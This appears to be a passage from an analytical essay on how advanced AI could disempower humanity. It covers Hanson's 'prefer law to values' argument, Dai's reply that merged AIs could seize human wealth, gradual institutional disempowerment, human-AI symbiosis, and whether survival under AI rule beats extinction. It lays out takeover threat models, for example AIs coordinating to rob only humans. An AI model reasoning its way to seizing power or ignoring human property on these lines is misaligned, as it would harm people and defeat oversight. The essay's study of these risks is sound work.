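The economist Robin Hanson thinks law could be that reason. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares a world of vastly more capable AIs to a country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to sell and care little whether the locals share their opinions. They mainly need low prices and neighbours who respect their property. In the same way, people could live comfortably off their holdings if the AIs "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans.

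On this argument, AIs would keep the law because they needed protection from one another, and the same law would protect people even if the AIs did not care about them.

Suppose people own 2 per cent of all wealth and a large number of AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each becomes about 2 per cent richer, but they also set a precedent for a majority robbing a minority. An AI loses overall if this precedent adds more than 2 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything. The AIs gain less from seizure when the human share is smaller, so retirees with a tiny share of a vast economy might be fairly safe. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have particular reason to protect owners who could no longer compete.

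In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai replied to Hanson that merged AIs would not need law among themselves, so trying to preserve human law for their use would probably be futile. In the example above, a single merged AI has nobody left who could rob it, so the precedent set by robbing humans would not endanger it, and even a 2 per cent gain would be worth taking.

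Dai adds that AIs people can shut down or alter would make poor merger partners, so they might be left out and at a disadvantage.

Present AIs cannot merge in this way, so Hanson's argument could hold for a while. For shared law to last, though, several things would have to be true:

- *No AI or group of AIs could defeat or absorb the rest.* One reader of Hanson's essay made this point, objecting that the law would need effective ways to prevent anyone from centralising power.
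- *An exception for humans would be hard to make.* Colonial courts often protected settlers' property carefully while settlers took native land. AIs that could verify one another's commitments might agree to rob only humans, without fearing that they would be next.
- *People would own enough to live on.* The *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. Most people would need support from richer people or from governments, and they would be competing with AIs for land and energy.

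A dominant AI fails the first condition by definition. It might still respect human property, but only as a policy that it could change. Another reader asked why designers who could make AIs value the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson offers law as an alternative to getting an AI's values right, but if law depends on the AI's goodwill, designers would still have to get its respect for law right.

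### When institutions no longer need people

People might lose their institutions even if no AI broke the law or tried to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and cooperation, which limits how badly they can treat people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

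If AI replaces human labour, institutions will depend less on people, and some of the ways people deliberately influence them will weaken. For example, a strike achieves nothing when machines can do the strikers' jobs. Firms and governments that keep people involved will tend to lose to competitors that do not, so the change could happen without any plot.

Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and that pay for labour had long accounted for about 60 per cent of its output. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. Without wages or a replacement, firms would make things for whoever had the money.

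Culture has depended on people too, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually declined with them. If AIs write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point of the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they bring to politics and the economy. Kulveit and colleagues instead describe culture, politics and the economy as all influencing one another, which seems more plausible, since a company can use its profits to shape both opinion and law.

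Absorption may not look like replacement at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs acting alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less faithfully, the drift away from those values could begin while people still hold the jobs.

### A state without taxpayers

A government that cares only about revenue would still fund schools if they brought in more tax than they cost. If it collects a third of all income, like the ruler in Olson's example, a school programme that costs $10 billion and raises what its pupils will produce by $45 billion brings in $15 billion.

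Now suppose machines do most of the work, and the same $10 billion of schooling adds only $6 billion to output. The government gets back $2 billion in tax and loses $8 billion. If it instead spent the $10 billion on a power station for data centres that added $60 billion to the profits of AI companies, it would get back $20 billion. The government now has a financial interest in funding power stations rather than schools, although its officials and tax rate are the same.

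Voters could still demand schools. But governments have also depended on people to staff their police and armies, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated weapons would not face such refusals, and automated surveillance might let it stop the crowd from gathering. AIs might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens, or even ministers, to follow without AI help. Elections could continue while having less and less effect on what the government did, leaving parliament in place but without its function, like many institutions under indirect rule.

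Kulveit and colleagues warn that one obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, could make the political problem worse. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, and supporting citizens with government payments would reverse that dependence. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the text that AI models process and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

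Both papers compare this future to *rentier states*, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. *Position* wrongly claims that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments provide free schooling and health care, and many citizens have government jobs, but citizens cannot vote their rulers out. These countries are better evidence that people without power can live comfortably than that they will become destitute.

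The evidence that oil wealth weakens democracy is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tended to make countries less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals generally did not. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. All these states still needed human officials and soldiers, so none shows how a government would act if it didn't need people at all.

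Kulveit and colleagues call comfort without influence *relative disempowerment*. They compare it to the position of many indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and audiences for their art but little influence over the states around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people cannot reliably meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them for land and energy.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

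*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people own capital as well as earning wages. If AIs own nothing, all the income they generate goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition among copies could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which films, ideas and products succeeded.

The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies seem unlikely to lose control if their AIs are loyal and tell them the truth, because they are few enough to coordinate and would have every reason to. The essay's rough guess is that disempowerment of all humans, despite well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

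This objection is convincing about the richest and most powerful people, but people without shares or high office would lose influence either way.

Even owners could lose their position if AIs came to control some wealth. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year after spending, while AIs own the other 10 per cent and theirs grow by 15 per cent. After 50 years people own just under half of everything, and after a century less than 10 per cent. By then they are also nearly 14,000 times as rich as when they started, so they might not notice anything wrong. The reply is that people don't need to let AIs own wealth and, according to the essay, face no competitive pressure to do so.

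The essay nevertheless describes a way it might happen. People who enjoy flattering AIs, or profit from giving them more freedom, adopt beliefs that justify this. Those who object start fewer AI businesses, so their share of the economy shrinks. Customers choose AIs that play down the long-term danger. The essay presents this story as more convincing than expected, but less convincing than the threat from AIs that actively seek power.

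Much of the dispute is about what alignment means. An AI that faithfully serves a company might help it replace its staff and lobby against regulation. Giving every citizen a loyal AI would help, but a government running a million stronger AIs could still outmanoeuvre the citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that these scenarios leave out resistance. The feedback in them always makes matters worse, as if societies drifting towards disaster would not respond with strikes, new parties or bans. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, which could redirect or reverse the trend. History supports this, though plenty of resistance has also failed.

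All these replies apply to a world where people still have enforceable property rights and some control over governments. A dominant AI could take over such a world at any point, and the later it did so, the less it would lose by ignoring people.

### Humans and AI as one organism

Some biologists consider a closer kind of absorption, in which people and AI become parts of a single living system. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, compare this to the merger of two microbes that produced complex cells. Humans and AI could form an *evolutionary individual*, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole, only if combinations of the two varied, produced offspring that resembled them, and differed in how many offspring they left.

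This could happen without either side intending it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, that look yellow when mixed equally. Rogers and McConnell grew mixtures in 60 wells and every two days chose 30 of them to "reproduce", moving two small samples from each into fresh wells. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every mixture after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest mixtures, both strains survived.

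A rule imposed from outside made the two strains succeed or fail as a mixture, although they had not evolved to cooperate. Rainey suggests that a society could do the same to people and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copying parents' algorithms to their children's devices. He also worries that a malevolent government could exploit this.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) separates three routes:

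| Route | What would provide inheritance | What selection would act on |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that does not reproduce | Human genes and culture; retraining preserves the AI's own improvements | People, according to how well they fit in with the AI. The combination has no offspring, so it is not yet an individual |
| AIs that reproduce and evolve | AIs pass their variations to their copies, and remain reliably paired with people | The partnership, once both sides tend to succeed or fail together |
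| AI passed from parents to children | A stable rule gives children AIs derived from their parents' | Human–AI pairs, if inherited differences between them affect how many descendants they leave |

Today's language models broadly fit the first route. The second would need ways to stop AIs from reproducing at their partners' expense, the usual difficulty in symbiosis. Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate for a new individual.

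The third route is very slow because it depends on human generations. Ten generations take well over two centuries, while developers replace AI models within months. The process could be much faster in Rainey's example of a business. A company might store its routines and decisions in an AI, copy that AI to new branches, and recruit people to work under it. If the most successful branches produced more branches like themselves, selection would favour companies that hired and kept people who complied with the AI.

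### What would the human share be?

Supporters of such a union often stress what both sides could gain. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that life became more complex largely through mergers of simpler parts, and that humans already live in symbiosis with their technology. On this view, AI extends a collective intelligence that people belong to, rather than forming a rival species. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Hochberg says the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more stable forms of life.

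But a merger may create a more stable whole without making its parts better off. The same article suggests that humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Rainey points out that this resembles the subordinate position of mitochondria. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the side that began the merger will end up in charge.

Humans could be in an even weaker position than mitochondria. A cell cannot easily replace its mitochondria, but machines can generate energy without people, and an AI needs human reproduction only if it needs humans. A meaningful human share would therefore require more than being useful to the AI. It would have to include some influence over what the union did, such as a veto, the freedom to leave, or a fixed weight for human wishes in the AI's goals.

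*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) offers one way to test for partnership between humans and AI. Humans and AI could evolve as a unit without thinking as one, and Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a mind with it. At the highest level, the human and the AI would share memories of events, each could change what the other recalled or inferred, and the person's goals would still govern how the two corrected errors. Shi finds early forms of the middle levels today, but no established case of the highest. The requirement that people can still correct the AI separates partnership from dependence, because someone may be unable to work without an AI and also unable to correct it.

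### Would competition preserve human values?

If people lost control, something like their values might still survive among the AIs, though many writers fear they would not. In a world of trillions of competing AIs, any that devoted resources to kindness or beauty might lose to those that devoted everything to expansion.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged this in a talk in December 2025. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that offers little variety, yet no single species has displaced all the others. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising in ways that counter it. Human values are products of competition too. Groups whose members helped one another could defeat lone individuals, so affection and anger at cheats were useful. AIs in similar circumstances might develop similar values, and language models have already learned a great deal about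 ours from human writing.

According to Millidge, this requires the agents to be roughly equal in power, gain from cooperating, communicate well, and remember how others behaved. They must also face some risk of betrayal, because many values exist to discourage it. It must also be too hard for them to calculate the best action every time, so that general rules such as "do not steal" are worth following.

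He accepts that AIs might not meet these conditions. AIs that could read one another's thoughts would have little use for trust. Very capable ones might calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, and others might merge and have nobody left to cooperate with. A dominant AI would not meet the condition of equal power, so the argument is about a world where no AI becomes dominant.

A more basic objection is that cooperation among AIs need not extend to humans. People evolved kindness under these conditions and still confine billions of chickens in cages, because chickens cannot form alliances or retaliate. AIs would be considerate towards one another because they were roughly equal, and humans would not be their equals. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to AIs so that people could take part, but a faster connection would not by itself make a person equal to an AI.

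He also imagines minds combining into a much larger one, which might have to offer values that many different minds could accept, as liberal societies attract people who disagree about religion. That would be a hopeful route to a singleton, but only if joining was voluntary, because an AI that could take what it wanted from a smaller mind would not need to persuade it.

### Is survival always the better outcome?

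Elimination would end every human life and nearly everything that people value for its own sake, such as friendships and families. Some values might outlast us if the AI had acquired them from its training. Someone who cares mainly that the universe contains knowledge or happiness might therefore prefer extinction by a curious, happy AI to a future where people survived but an AI filled the rest of space with something worthless. Most people also care about particular people and places, and an AI that replaced us could not preserve those just by sharing our values.

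Absorption would keep people alive but might not preserve their values. Most pupils of Canada's residential schools survived, but the schools did lasting damage to Indigenous languages within a few generations. An AI that raised, taught and entertained children could probably change what people wanted much more thoroughly. Later generations might sincerely approve of the result, so their approval would be a poor test of whether anything had been lost.

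The best argument that surviving under an AI's rule is better than extinction is that survivors may recover what they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. An AI might break down, split into factions or change its mind, and survivors could then rebuild. This advantage shrinks as the AI's rule becomes more secure, and disappears if that rule never ends.

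Some philosophers and researchers think some kinds of survival would be worse than extinction. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued in 2016 that preventing futures with suffering on an astronomical scale deserves far more attention than it gets. Suppose we score elimination as 0, a comfortable life without influence as +3 and lasting torment as −10. Absorption is then better on average if the chance of torment is below about 23 per cent. If torment scores −100, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. Whether absorption is better therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is, which people sharply disagree about.

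Torment could arise in several ways, even though an indifferent AI would gain nothing from torment itself. An AI might keep people in misery because they were useful, as farmers do with hens. It might have a distorted version of human values and preserve people in a form they would hate. Or two AIs might be in conflict, and one might threaten to hurt people because the other cared about them. This is a danger of the binding threats that worry Clifton.

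The slight concern that Greenblatt hopes for might therefore keep people alive in terrible conditions. Efforts to make an AI care about people would also have to make it care about what they want, including whether they want to go on living under its rule.
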